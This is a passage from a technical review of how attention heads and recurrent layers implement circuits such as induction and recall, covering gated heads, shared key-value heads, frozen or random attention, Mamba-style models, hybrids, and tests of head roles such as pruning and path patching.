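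The better perplexity has more than one possible cause. In an ordinary head, $W_O W_V$ is a single fixed matrix. With coordinate gates $g_i$ the head instead applies

$$W_O\, \text{diag}(g_i)\, W_V$$

to the tokens it attends to, and this matrix changes with the querying position. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to this nonlinearity and part to gates that are mostly near zero. Coordinate gates also remove most of the freedom to mix coordinates between $W_V$ and $W_O$, because with a gate in the middle only changes that rescale or reorder single coordinates still cancel. Each coordinate of a gated head's value therefore has a meaning of its own.

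Gates and sink terms do not make heads contribute more equally. Fu and colleagues averaged each head's gate over many tokens, using $1 - a_i$ for models without an explicit gate. They compared Llama 3.1, GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next, which uses Qiu and colleagues' gates. In all three, some heads' gates were open most of the time and many were almost always closed. In models they trained themselves, this imbalance grew early in training and then levelled off with all three designs.

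A head that opens only for rare patterns would also have a low average, so a low average doesn't show that a head is useless. Fu and colleagues cite experiments in which other researchers zeroed more than a quarter of the heads without losing accuracy, which suggests that many are dispensable. When Fu and colleagues added a penalty on unequal use to the training objective, the model used its heads more equally, and they report better performance for models of 0.6 to 2 billion parameters. The imbalance therefore results from ordinary training on these designs, and the designs don't require it.

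### What an off switch does for surplus heads

In the single-location model, where a layer has to return the one informative token, an idle head keeps adding irrelevant tokens to the output. For example, suppose there are five tokens, no noise, and two heads that look for opposite signs of the signal. The informative token scores 10 with the first head and −10 with the second, while all other tokens score 0. The first head puts nearly all its weight on the informative token, but the second has to spread its weight over the four irrelevant ones, 0.25 each. Averaging the two heads gives the informative token a weight of 0.5 and each irrelevant token 0.125, which produces an error of 0.31. Multiplying the output by a fixed factor can lower this to 0.20 at best.

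Giving each head a sink term with a score of 5 and doubling the layer's output reduces the idle head's total weight to 0.03 and the error to about 0.0002.

Sagitova and colleagues prove more generally that if a signal and its opposite both occur with some minimum probability, ordinary softmax heads always leave some error. Giving each head's output its own learned weight doesn't remove the error, because the weights are the same for every sequence while the idle head changes from one sequence to the next. With sink terms, the error goes to zero as the signal gets stronger.

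They also removed trained heads one at a time. With eight heads and four hidden directions, every design could lose about four heads without much damage. Removing more hurt layers with sink terms, and layers whose heads share one normalisation, more than it hurt ordinary softmax layers. This suggests that the remaining heads in those two designs had more distinct functions, each of which the layer needed.

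Ordinary transformers have more ways to deal with idle heads than this model. Its tokens are all random and pass through the heads unchanged, so no token can become a sink with a value of zero. In a language model, the first token can play that role, and value matrices, output matrices and MLP layers can filter out irrelevant content. The model illustrates why an off switch is useful, but a real model probably gains less from having one built in.

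### Heads that share keys and values

When a language model writes text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes a lot of memory. Many recent models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several heads use the same key matrix and the same value matrix. Each head keeps its own query and output matrices. With $g$ for the group of head $h$, its two circuits are

$$(W_Q^h)^\top W_K^g \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_O^h\, W_V^g$$

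Heads in a group can still attend to different places because they have different queries and separate softmaxes. In the earlier example of "5 − 3 =", two heads could fetch the two digits through the same value matrix and write them to different coordinates. But if one head fetches a number and another a word's gender, both properties must fit into the shared value. Sharing therefore restricts what information heads can carry more than where they can attend. Qiu and colleagues' model had four key-value pairs for its 32 heads, and doubling this to eight lowered its perplexity only from 6.026 to 5.979.

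Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that sharing keys and values also concentrates circuits in fewer heads. The study compares three sizes of Pythia, in which every head has its own keys and values, with three sizes of Qwen2.5, in which groups of six or seven heads share them. To test induction, Venkatesh used 200 random sequences in which a token A is followed by B and then appears again at the end, and ablated heads one after another until the models had lost 80% of their ability to predict B.

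The table leaves out the smallest Pythia model, which could not do the task. The last column is the number of ablations multiplied by the group size, which is the largest number of heads the ablations could have affected.

| Model | Heads in the model | Heads per group | Ablations for 80% damage | Heads affected at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 1 | 22 | 22 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 1 | 28 | 28 |
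| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 7 | 6 | 42 |

Induction is far more concentrated in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia if we count ablations. But ablating a shared value silences every head that uses it, so one ablation in Qwen2.5 can silence as many heads as six or seven in Pythia. If we count heads instead, the two larger Qwen2.5 models may not be more concentrated at all. Venkatesh describes the effect of shared values as part of the mechanism. In one sense it is, because the design makes several heads depend on one value, but this would be true even if training had distributed the induction heads identically in both families.

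The contrast is greater on two other tasks. The first is identifying which of two named people receives an object, where one ablation was enough in every Qwen2.5 model but Pythia required two to five. The second is recalling facts, tested on those that all models in a family could recall. One ablation was again enough in Qwen2.5, compared with 50 to 135 in Pythia.

These results are harder to interpret, because in the two larger Qwen2.5 models the decisive ablation is in the first layer. All later layers build on that layer's output, so removing part of it may damage the model's processing of text in general. This is likely, because in both models the most important heads for the names and for the facts belong to the same first-layer group, although the two tasks have little in common. Venkatesh ablated parts of other layers and found no damage, but this doesn't show that the first-layer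 group is specific to either task. A better check would be to test whether the ablated model can still predict ordinary text.

The paper is also inconsistent about fact recall in the smallest Qwen2.5 model. According to its table, one ablation is enough to cause 80% damage, but a passage in the text puts the number at eight and treats the drop from eight to one as a sudden transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A separate measurement supports some difference between the sizes, since removing the first layer's attention cut accuracy on facts by 36% in the smallest model and by over 90% in the larger two. But here too, the text attributes the damage to a single shared part and the table to the whole layer.

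Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokeniser and training method, as Venkatesh acknowledges. For the facts, Pythia had to complete sentences, while Qwen2.5 had to answer questions. Isolating the effect of sharing values would require training matched models with and without it. Without such models, the comparison mainly shows that a single ablation is a much larger intervention in models with shared values.

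### Heads with their own part of the stream

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) describes a transformer that reserves part of the residual stream for each head, which is meant to make the heads' functions easier to identify. Its 516-dimensional stream has six channels of 86 dimensions, one for each head in a layer. In the strictest version, a head takes its values only from its own channel and writes only to that channel. In a looser version, the heads exchange information through a six-by-six table of numbers, each of which sets how strongly one head's whole channel feeds into another's. This table has 36 entries, while an unrestricted matrix over the full stream would have 266,256.

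The separation applies only to the information heads move. Queries and keys can still read the whole residual stream, so where a head attends can depend on the output of any earlier head.

The design also splits the stream by which layers write to it. Attention layers write to a token stream, which starts as the embedding, and MLP layers write to a context stream, which starts at zero. Queries, keys and MLP inputs come from the sum of the two, but values come only from the token stream.

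Kerce and Fox trained models of about 29 million parameters on school materials in mathematics, science and reading. The separation between heads had a modest cost:

| What may mix between channels | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.42 | – |
| Attention through a six-by-six table, MLP layers freely | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Nothing in attention, MLP layers freely | 2.50 | 3.3% |
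| Nothing in attention or MLP layers | 2.62 | 7.9% |

More than half of the increase in loss from full separation comes from dividing the MLP layers. Because loss is logarithmic, the percentages make the increase look smaller than it is. A rise from 2.42 to 2.62 raises perplexity by about 22%. The full increase relative to an ordinary transformer is also larger than the table shows, because the model in the first row already has two streams. In a separate comparison with a larger vocabulary and shorter training, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67.

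In one variant, the token stream stays equal to the embedding, and attention writes to the context stream. A head therefore cannot pass on content that an earlier head has moved, which rules out V-composition. It can still use earlier heads' results in its queries and keys, as induction requires. The loss was 2.66, practically the same as with a token stream that changes. At this size and on these texts, the model apparently did not need to move content in several steps.

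Kerce and Fox tested whether the heads had become easier to interpret by measuring how often each head attended most strongly to the word that a pronoun or description refers to. In the version with separate attention channels, the best head did so in 48.3% of cases. In the version with free mixing, several heads did so in 25–30% of cases each, and none stood out. This difference is what one would expect if separate channels prevent heads from dividing the same content among themselves. The measure records only where a head attends, and Kerce and Fox did not remove the specialised head to check whether the model relied on it.

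The six-by-six tables can be read more directly because they are part of the computation itself. In an ordinary transformer, a researcher would have to estimate such connections from large matrices. In the first layers, most entries were close to one, so the heads shared information broadly. In the last layers, some entries reached about 3.5, and one head exchanged information strongly with many of the others. The tables don't show what information passes between the heads. They also come from a small model trained on carefully written lessons, and Kerce and Fox point out that such lessons probably make orderly structure easier to learn than ordinary web text does.

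## Which circuits form when attention is frozen or replaced

In all the designs discussed so far, each head learned where to attend during training. Some researchers have prevented this by freezing the query and key matrices at their random starting values. Others have studied models that use a different mechanism in place of softmax attention. If induction heads, or something like them, still appear, then learned query and key matrices can't be their cause.

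### Freezing one part at a time

*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) compares four versions of a Llama-style transformer with rotary encoding. In the standard version, training adjusts every weight. Frozen-MLP keeps the MLP layers at their random starting values. Frozen-QK instead keeps the query and key matrices at their random starting values, and trains the value matrices, the MLP layers and the embeddings. Its attention patterns are still computed from the residual stream, so they depend on the text, and training can change them by changing the residual stream.

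MixiT, short for "mixing transformer", removes this dependence as well. It has no queries or keys. Each position keeps its own vector and adds a mixture of the vectors at other positions, in random proportions that are the same for every text. Training adjusts everything else, including the value matrices.

Two of the tasks require a model to find a token by its content. In the retrieval task, the model reads up to 30 key-value pairs, then one of the keys, and must return that key's value. The k-hop task chains several induction steps. In "adcada", the first hop goes from the last "a" to the "d" after the previous "a", and the second goes from that "d" to the "c" after the earlier "d". The texts are 100 tokens long and require up to 16 hops.

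The last two columns give the loss in predicting Wikipedia articles and educational web pages, where lower is better.

| Model | k-hop | Retrieval | Loss, Wikipedia | Loss, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.99% | 100% | 2.78 | 3.05 |
| Frozen-MLP | 99.89% | 100% | – | – |
| Frozen-QK | 96.73% | 97.01% | 3.07 | 3.16 |
| MixiT | 48.58% | 11.24% | 3.73 | 4.08 |

MixiT fails completely at retrieval. Guessing at random among the values in the text would score about 13%, since the number of pairs varied from 1 to 30. Frozen-QK comes close to the standard model, but its accuracy fell sooner when Dong and colleagues increased the number of pairs while keeping the size of the models fixed.

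They also call Frozen-QK competitive at language modelling. Its perplexity is 12% higher than the standard model's on the web pages and 34% higher on Wikipedia, so the description is fairer for the web pages. MixiT's perplexity is 2.6 to 2.8 times the standard model's.

### How a random matrix can match tokens

An induction head matches the current token to the previous-token head's notes through the score

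$$e_i^\top W P\, e_{j-1}$$

where $W$ is the induction head's QK matrix and $P$ the previous-token head's OV matrix. Frozen-QK can't change $W$, but it can still learn $P$. One solution is to make $P$ equal to $W^\top$, which turns the score into

$$(W^\top e_i) \cdot (W^\top e_{j-1})$$

The same matrix has now transformed both tokens. If the tokens are identical, the score is the squared length of a vector and therefore positive. If they differ and the head is wide enough, their vectors are usually nearly perpendicular and the score is small.

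Suppose the name "Mira" has the embedding (1, 0), the name "Ola" has the embedding (0, 1), and a random $W$ has the rows (0.3, −1.2) and (0.9, 0.5).

| Current token | Token in the note | Score if the note is a plain copy | Score if $P = W^\top$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | Mira | 0.3 | 1.53 |
| Mira | Ola | −1.2 | −0.33 |
| Ola | Mira | 0.9 | −0.33 |
| Ola | Ola | 0.5 | 1.06 |

With plain copies, a head at "Ola" would attend more strongly to the note that contains "Mira". With the adapted notes, the head attends most strongly from each name to its own match. The QK circuit still determines where the head attends, but the learning now happens in the vectors that the circuit takes as input.

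The previous-token head also has frozen query and key weights, and it has to attend by position. With rotary encoding, training could make this possible by giving all embeddings a shared component $c$, which adds $c^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K\, c$ to every score. This term depends only on the distance between the two positions, and training could choose $c$ so that it peaks at a distance of one.

Dong and colleagues did not trace the matrices in this way, but they show the attention patterns of a two-layer Frozen-QK model on a retrieval example. A first-layer head attends to the previous token, and a second-layer head attends from the final key to the correct value. They did not ablate these heads, though it's hard to see how the model could reach 97% without some matching of this kind.

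They also prove that a single layer with frozen queries and keys can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on earlier positions. The theorem allows as many heads as needed, so it doesn't explain how a model with two layers and a few heads performs retrieval.

### Random transformers

A year earlier, Zhong and Andreas (2024) had frozen even more in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*. They trained only the token embeddings, the position vectors and the final matrix that produces the next-token scores, and left all the attention and MLP layers at their random starting weights.

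With two layers and a width of 1,024, these random transformers perfectly solved the retrieval task with up to 30 pairs. They also solved modular addition and ten-digit addition, and checked whether parentheses balanced. On retrieval, their attention patterns resembled those of an induction circuit. In a first-layer head, each value attended to its key, and in a second-layer head, the final key attended to the right value.

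Here $W$ and $P$ are fixed, so training has to find embeddings for which the product $WP$ happens to match each token with itself. A wide residual stream contains many random directions, so some are likely to be suitable. Zhong and Andreas call this subspace selection, and it needs a lot of spare width. On modular addition, a fully trained transformer of width 16 reached 97.2% accuracy, while a random one of the same width reached 1.3%.

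They conclude that some abilities are already present before training and need only the right encoding of the input. Retrieval depended mostly on learning that encoding. Accuracy was 100% when they trained only the embeddings, but 17.7% when they left the embeddings random and trained only the final matrix. An untrained transformer therefore does not retrieve anything from ordinary inputs, although training can find special inputs that let its random weights perform retrieval.

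Random transformers are poor at storing facts. In a test with 262,144 arbitrary associations, they memorised about 5%, compared with 81% for fully trained models of the same width. The stories they generated were grammatical but largely nonsensical. Dong and colleagues found that performance also worsens with depth, with accuracy on ten-digit addition falling from 100% with two layers to 24% with eight. They attribute this to random layers making the vectors of different tokens increasingly similar.

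### Tasks that need no search

MixiT matches or beats the standard transformer on several tasks, even though its mixing proportions are random and never change.

| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Memorising arbitrary associations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
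| Telling positive from negative reviews | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |

In ten-digit addition, the digits that must be combined are always in the same positions, so a model doesn't have to search for them. A review's sentiment depends largely on which words it contains, and a rough mixture of those words preserves much of that information. The MLP layers can learn to extract the relevant information from a fixed mixture. More heads can help because each one provides a different mixture. MixiT improved with more heads on addition and parentheses, but the number of heads made no difference on reviews.

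Dong and colleagues also tested memorisation in a harder comparison between smaller models. The standard model memorised all 262,144 associations, or 2.98 bits per trained parameter. Frozen-QK memorised 69% (2.25 bits), MixiT 67% (2.18 bits) and Frozen-MLP only 19% (1.13 bits). (The paper's text assigns the 1.13 figure to Frozen-QK, but the accuracies and parameter counts in its table show that it belongs to Frozen-MLP.) Freezing the MLP layers thus hurts memorisation most and barely affects retrieval, while making attention independent of the text hurts retrieval more than memorisation. Learned attention still seems to help with memorisation, since the standard model stores more bits per trained parameter than Frozen-QK does.

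### Is there a bias towards specialised circuits?

The Frozen-QK results show that text-dependent attention patterns and trainable content are enough for training to build a mechanism that finds tokens by content. Dong and colleagues suggest that the transformer has "a built-in inductive bias towards forming specialized circuits", because such circuits form even without learned attention weights. But retrieval and k-hop require finding tokens by content, so any model that solves them needs some mechanism for this. The experiments therefore don't show that transformers favour such circuits when they could do without them.

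The failure of MixiT doesn't show this either. Dong and colleagues attribute it to MixiT's linear attention layers, which can't compute a nonlinear function such as induction. But this explanation leaves out the MLP layers, which are nonlinear. With enough heads and a wide enough residual stream, MixiT could in principle pack the whole text into one vector and let an MLP layer search it, as a very large one-layer transformer could. The experiment shows that training didn't find such a solution at the sizes tested.

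Testing for a preference would require a task that a model can solve with or without content-based circuits. The five tasks on which MixiT does well would be suitable, but Dong and colleagues compare accuracy on them without examining what the standard model's heads do.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It adds a separate component for copying from the text to an ordinary transformer, so induction heads are no longer the only way to copy. A head counted as an induction head if it gave more than 30% of its attention to the correct position on repeated sequences of random tokens. Ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 such heads. The transformer inside the new model had 4, although the new model copied better. The number of induction heads that form therefore depends heavily on how much the model needs them. The remaining four could reflect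 a bias of the architecture or work that the new component doesn't do.

### Recall without a softmax

Recurrent models offer a different comparison, because they have to solve the same recall tasks with different parts. They keep a memory of fixed size, called the state, and update it with each token. Many recent ones, including state-space models such as Mamba, work roughly like this:

$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t\, q_t$$

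The matrix $S_t$ is the state, and $a_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the old state survives. The vectors $k_t$, $v_t$ and $q_t$ play the roles of key, value and query. Multiplying the recurrence out gives

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} (a_{j+1} \cdots a_t)\,(k_j \cdot q_t)\, v_j$$

This is an attention head with no softmax and with weights that fade with distance. Without the exponential, it's harder for the head to single out one item. Two random keys of 64 dimensions overlap by about one eighth of their squared length. If the state holds 64 wrong items as well as the right one, the wrong ones together add noise about as strong as the right value. A softmax head can suppress them by scaling up all its scores.

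Before updating its state, Mamba also applies a short convolution, which blends each position's vector with those of the three positions before it. Each coordinate has its own learned blending weights, which are the same for every text. The convolution can therefore do the job of a previous-token head. It also resembles the smeared keys that let one-layer transformers learn induction.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, used activation patching to find out how different architectures recall. They trained small models on texts like "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the answer is 3. The actual texts had 32 key-value pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values. They replaced the relevant key, the first "C" in this example, with another token so that the models could no longer answer, then restored the original vector at a single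 position between the first and second layers.

The position that restores the correct answer shows what the first layer has done. If it is the value's position, the first layer has moved information about the key there, as in an induction circuit. If it is the final position, the first layer has already retrieved the answer. The table gives the probability of the correct answer for models of width 256.

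| Model | Intact | Key replaced | Restored at the key | Restored at the value | Restored at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 29.9% |

Based, which alternates short convolutions with attention layers that have no softmax, works in two steps like a transformer, with a convolution in place of the previous-token head. Mamba and DeltaNet do the task in one layer. Arora and colleagues found that in nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task, the convolution in that layer moved information about the key to the position after the value. On "Mira Lund met Mira", the model would store "Lund" under the key "Mira" when it reaches "met", then look up that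 key in its state when "Mira" comes up again.

Mamba didn't learn the recall task when Arora and colleagues removed its convolution or shortened it to cover only the current token. Letting the convolution cover one earlier token as well was enough. But a short convolution doesn't guarantee success, since Hyena has one too.

The result was different when keys and values didn't have to be adjacent. Arora and colleagues generated texts with a hidden tree structure and asked about pairs linked in the tree, at varying distances. On this task, Mamba reached 93.4% even without a convolution, and restoring the vector at the value now brought the answer back. This version had learned to recall in two steps across two layers, as a transformer does. Ordinary Mamba models, which have the convolution, still retrieved the answer in a single layer. The same state-space layers can thus support either solution,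 and which one forms depends on the task and the model's other components.

### How much the convolution explains

Some of the apparent need for a convolution may come from the training settings. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, recovered much of Mamba's recall without the convolution by tuning the learning rate, according to Boesch and Wee (2026) in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*.

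Boesch and Wee tested this in one-layer models with about 29,000 parameters and a state of 1,024 numbers, on recall with 32 pairs. In a model related to DeltaNet, which erases what the state holds under a key before storing a new value there, adding a convolution raised accuracy from 52% to 98%. With a better learning rate, the version without a convolution reached 87%, so most of the convolution's benefit in this model comes from making the solution easier to learn. In Mamba-2, a newer version of Mamba, adding a convolution raised accuracy from 15% to 59%, and the version without one never got above 17% at any learning rate tested.

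A second failure came from training rather than a limit of memory. The models had to remember only four pairs, but a long stretch of distractors separated the pairs from the question. Recurrent models that had handled 32 pairs did no better than chance, while a two-layer attention model answered perfectly. Boesch and Wee then trained the same recurrent design on short distances first and longer ones later. Accuracy in one model rose from 2% to 100%, and 7 of 10 runs succeeded instead of 1 of 10, so the design was able to represent the solution. These results are preliminary and not peer-reviewed, and they come from tiny models on artificial tasks.

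### Recurrent models trained on text

In *Towards Universality* (2024), Wang, Ge and colleagues looked for an induction circuit in a 130-million-parameter Mamba model trained on ordinary text. They used path patching, which replaces activations only along chosen connections. On texts of the form "A B … A", the state in layer 17 of 24 mattered most for predicting B. Information about A and B entered this state one position after B, where the convolution had combined them. Arora and colleagues found the same delay in models trained on artificial data. The delay isn't necessary, because the convolution could combine A and B at B itself, and Wang and colleagues couldn't explain it.

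They also compared the features of this Mamba model with those of a Pythia transformer trained on the same dataset with the same tokeniser. They found the features using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 for a second Pythia model trained from a different random start. Changing the architecture therefore altered the detected features only slightly more than changing the random start did. However, the best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, and sparse autoencoders capture only some of what a model represents.

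In all the models that can recall, one component links an item to what came before it, and another later finds the item by its content. The task requires both functions, but the architecture determines how the model performs them, including whether a head or a convolution makes the link, at which position the model stores it, and whether the process takes one layer or two.

The form a circuit takes affects how well it works. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) studied retrieval in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Each question requires both recalling the answer and finding its letter. In the transformer Llama 3.1, a gather head collects each answer option into the line break that ends it. An aggregate head in a later layer then attends from the final position to these line breaks and picks out the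 right one. As in an induction circuit, one head prepares local summaries and another searches them.

Bick and colleagues cut Llama 3.1 down to its first 16 layers, plus the MLP and one attention head from each of the next two layers, a gather head followed by an aggregate head. This reduced model scored 66% on MMLU. Removing either head lowered the score to about 25%, the level of guessing, while scores on tests of knowledge stayed the same. The complete model depended less on the two heads. In a retrieval task with 20 pairs, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head, so other heads can partly make up for their loss.

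The same two steps also appeared in two Mamba models, but with blurrier patterns. The gathering parts took in tokens from neighbouring answer options, and the aggregating parts spread their weight to tokens around the line breaks. A reduced Llama needed one aggregate head to keep 98% of its score. A Mamba-2 model needed two to keep 95%, and Falcon-Mamba, which uses the original Mamba design, needed four of its smaller units to keep 86%. The Mamba-2 model learned by imitating Llama, so it's no surprise that its retrieval heads sit in the same two layers as Llama's. Falcon-Mamba is better evidence that the two steps arise independently of attention. Its retrieval heads are also near the middle of the network, in layers 35 and 36 of 64.

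Bick and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Arora and colleagues, who reported different mechanisms in transformers and state-space models. They attribute the difference to the other study's use of shallow models and artificial tasks. The difference is also partly one of description, since Arora and colleagues themselves count Mamba's convolution and lookup as a form of induction, even though both happen inside one layer.

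### When a model has both

Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with a few attention layers, and either kind could learn to do the retrieval during training. In Zamba2, a hybrid with 7 billion parameters, Bick and colleagues disabled nine attention heads at the final position only and left all the recurrent layers intact. The MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while knowledge scores stayed at 70%. The trained model evidently relied on attention for most of its retrieval.

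In another experiment, they trained the layers of a Mamba-2 model one at a time to imitate the corresponding layers of Llama. The combined layers nearly matched Llama on knowledge but scored 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. Replacing one layer at a time with Llama's original mostly had little effect or lowered the score, but replacing the layer with the strongest aggregate heads raised it to 50%. Using only one attention head from that layer raised it to 44%. Retrieval therefore accounts for a large part of the difference between the two models, and much of that retrieval depends on very few heads.

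*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in hybrid models, the recurrent layers help build the query that determines what to retrieve, while softmax attention does the lookup.

Studies disagree on whether recurrent layers can also do the lookup themselves. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), researchers let hybrids read a text, then reset either the attention layers' stored keys and values or the recurrent state before asking a question. They conclude that the recurrent state does not work as a memory in which the model can look things up. *The Key Handoff* (2026) reports that it can, at least in the recurrent layers after the last attention layer. In all four hybrids tested, swapping the memory of these layers without changing the query made the answer stored in the new memory more likely. The two results may be compatible, because in normal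 use the last attention layer has already made the correct answer much more likely than the alternatives. What the later layers read from their memory can then change the probabilities without determining which answer the model gives.

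## Roles assigned to single heads and how they are tested

Calling a trained head a "gather head" or an "induction head" is a claim about what it does, and the evidence for such claims varies in strength. Some are based only on where the head attends, while others are based on experiments in which researchers remove the head, replace its output, or insert its output from one text while the model processes another.

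### Reading attention patterns

The simplest method is to compare a head's attention with existing linguistic labels. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) did this for all 144 heads of BERT-base in *What Does BERT Look At?*. They took the word each head attends to most strongly as its prediction, a scoring method that Catteau and colleagues later applied to small BERT models.

Grammatically related words are often neighbours, so a head that always attended to the next word would also score well. The table therefore compares the best head for each relation with the best rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word.

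| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Article or other determiner and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun that modifies another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The distance between words can fully explain the score for nouns that modify nouns, but not the scores for determiners and objects. Picking the best of 144 heads inflates the scores a little, but is very unlikely to add 40 points. No single head does well on grammar as a whole.

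Clark and colleagues also found four heads that put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five that did so for the next token. Another head linked mentions of the same person or thing correctly in 65% of cases, close to the 69% of a simple rule-based program. When the direct-object head had no object to process, it attended mostly to the token that separates passages. Clark and colleagues suspected that this was a way for the head to do nothing, which is how later work explains attention sinks.

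Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, found similar heads among the 48 that process the source sentence in translation models. They also found a first-layer head that attends to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, this head picked out the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon one.

Models with the same design learned grammar to different degrees from different texts. In English–Russian models, the best head for getting from a verb to its subject was right 77% of the time after training on subtitles, compared with 45% after training on WMT, a standard translation dataset. Always picking the word at a fixed distance from the verb was right 45% and 35% of the time, respectively. Voita and colleagues suggest that the subject matters more for choosing a verb form in subtitles, which contain far more first-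 and second-person subjects. But the subtitle model also had more than twice as much training data, which could explain some of the difference.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The attention weights of a head that attends to direct objects contain information about grammar, but the model's predictions may not depend on it. In 2019, researchers argued about whether they do.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different attention weights could lead to the same predictions, and that the learned weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of which words mattered. Different weights can have the same effect because, on a long text, a head's weights can vary in more ways than its output can. With 200 tokens, the weights can vary in 199 independent ways, because they must sum to one. If the head's values have 64 dimensions, its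 output has only 64 numbers, so at least 135 independent changes to the weights leave the output exactly the same.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a test has to take the whole model into account. Editing attention weights by hand can produce weights that the model would never compute, so they proposed training a model end to end to produce the alternative weights. They also compared learned weights with uniform ones, measured how much weights vary between random seeds, and tested how useful one trained model's frozen weights are in another model. Even when they found reliable alternatives, these did poorly on the frozen-weights test, so the original weights contained something useful that the alternatives lacked.

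Jain and Wallace's finding that a prediction doesn't single out one attention pattern is compatible with Wiegreffe and Pinter's finding that learned patterns are not arbitrary. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply concerned recurrent models with an attention mechanism. In transformers, the vector at a word's position in a later layer already contains information from other words, so attention to that position need not mean attention to that word. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the debate as unlikely to be settled soon. An attention pattern can suggest a single head's role, but that hypothesis needs to be tested by experiment.

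### Removing heads

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed a large percentage of heads from trained models without much loss of performance. Kadem and Zheng report that Michel and colleagues zeroed BERT's heads one at a time and found that most contributed little, and that the heads with the highest attention weights weren't always the most important.

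Voita and colleagues used training to determine which heads to remove. They multiplied each head's output by a learned gate, added a penalty for open gates, and continued training the part of the model that processes the source sentence. Nearly all the gates ended up fully open or fully closed. Keeping 4 of the 48 heads was enough to stay within 0.25 points of the original BLEU score (a measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 100) on subtitles, and keeping 10 was enough to stay within 0.15 points on WMT.

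The heads with clear positional or grammatical roles were the last to be removed, which supports the roles that Voita and colleagues had assigned from attention patterns. Kadem and Zheng's review states that positional heads were among the least important in this study, but the original paper reports the opposite.

The other 38 or 44 heads may have been doing useful work before they were pruned. Training continued during pruning, so the surviving heads could take over work from the removed ones. The experiment therefore measures how many heads the task needs rather than how many the original model used. In preliminary tests, pruned models scored 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than models trained from scratch with equally few heads. Surplus heads may therefore help a model learn even if it can later do without them.

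Michel and colleagues removed heads without retraining, which gives better evidence about the trained model than removing heads and then retraining. But even if performance drops only slightly, other parts of the model may have made up for the removed heads.

### A circuit for choosing a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how heads in the smallest GPT-2 model depend on one another, rather than only removing heads one at a time. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". To get this right, it is enough to find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the other.

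GPT-2 gives "Mary" a higher score than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences. The right name's score is higher by 3.56 on average, which makes it about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for GPT-2 on the task, presumably because the paper also counts a prediction as wrong when GPT-2 gives the highest score to a word that is neither name.

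The circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Position where it acts | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | First "John" | Record that "John" came before "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | "went" | Send the same signal by another route |
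| Inhibition heads | Final "to" | Second "John" | Make name movers attend less to "John" |
| Name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | Final "to" | Varies | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are removed |

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. They let the replacement affect only one route, such as the direct one from the head to the final scores. If the lead of "Mary" dropped sharply, that route mattered. They then looked for the heads that affected the name movers' queries, and continued back through the network in the same way.

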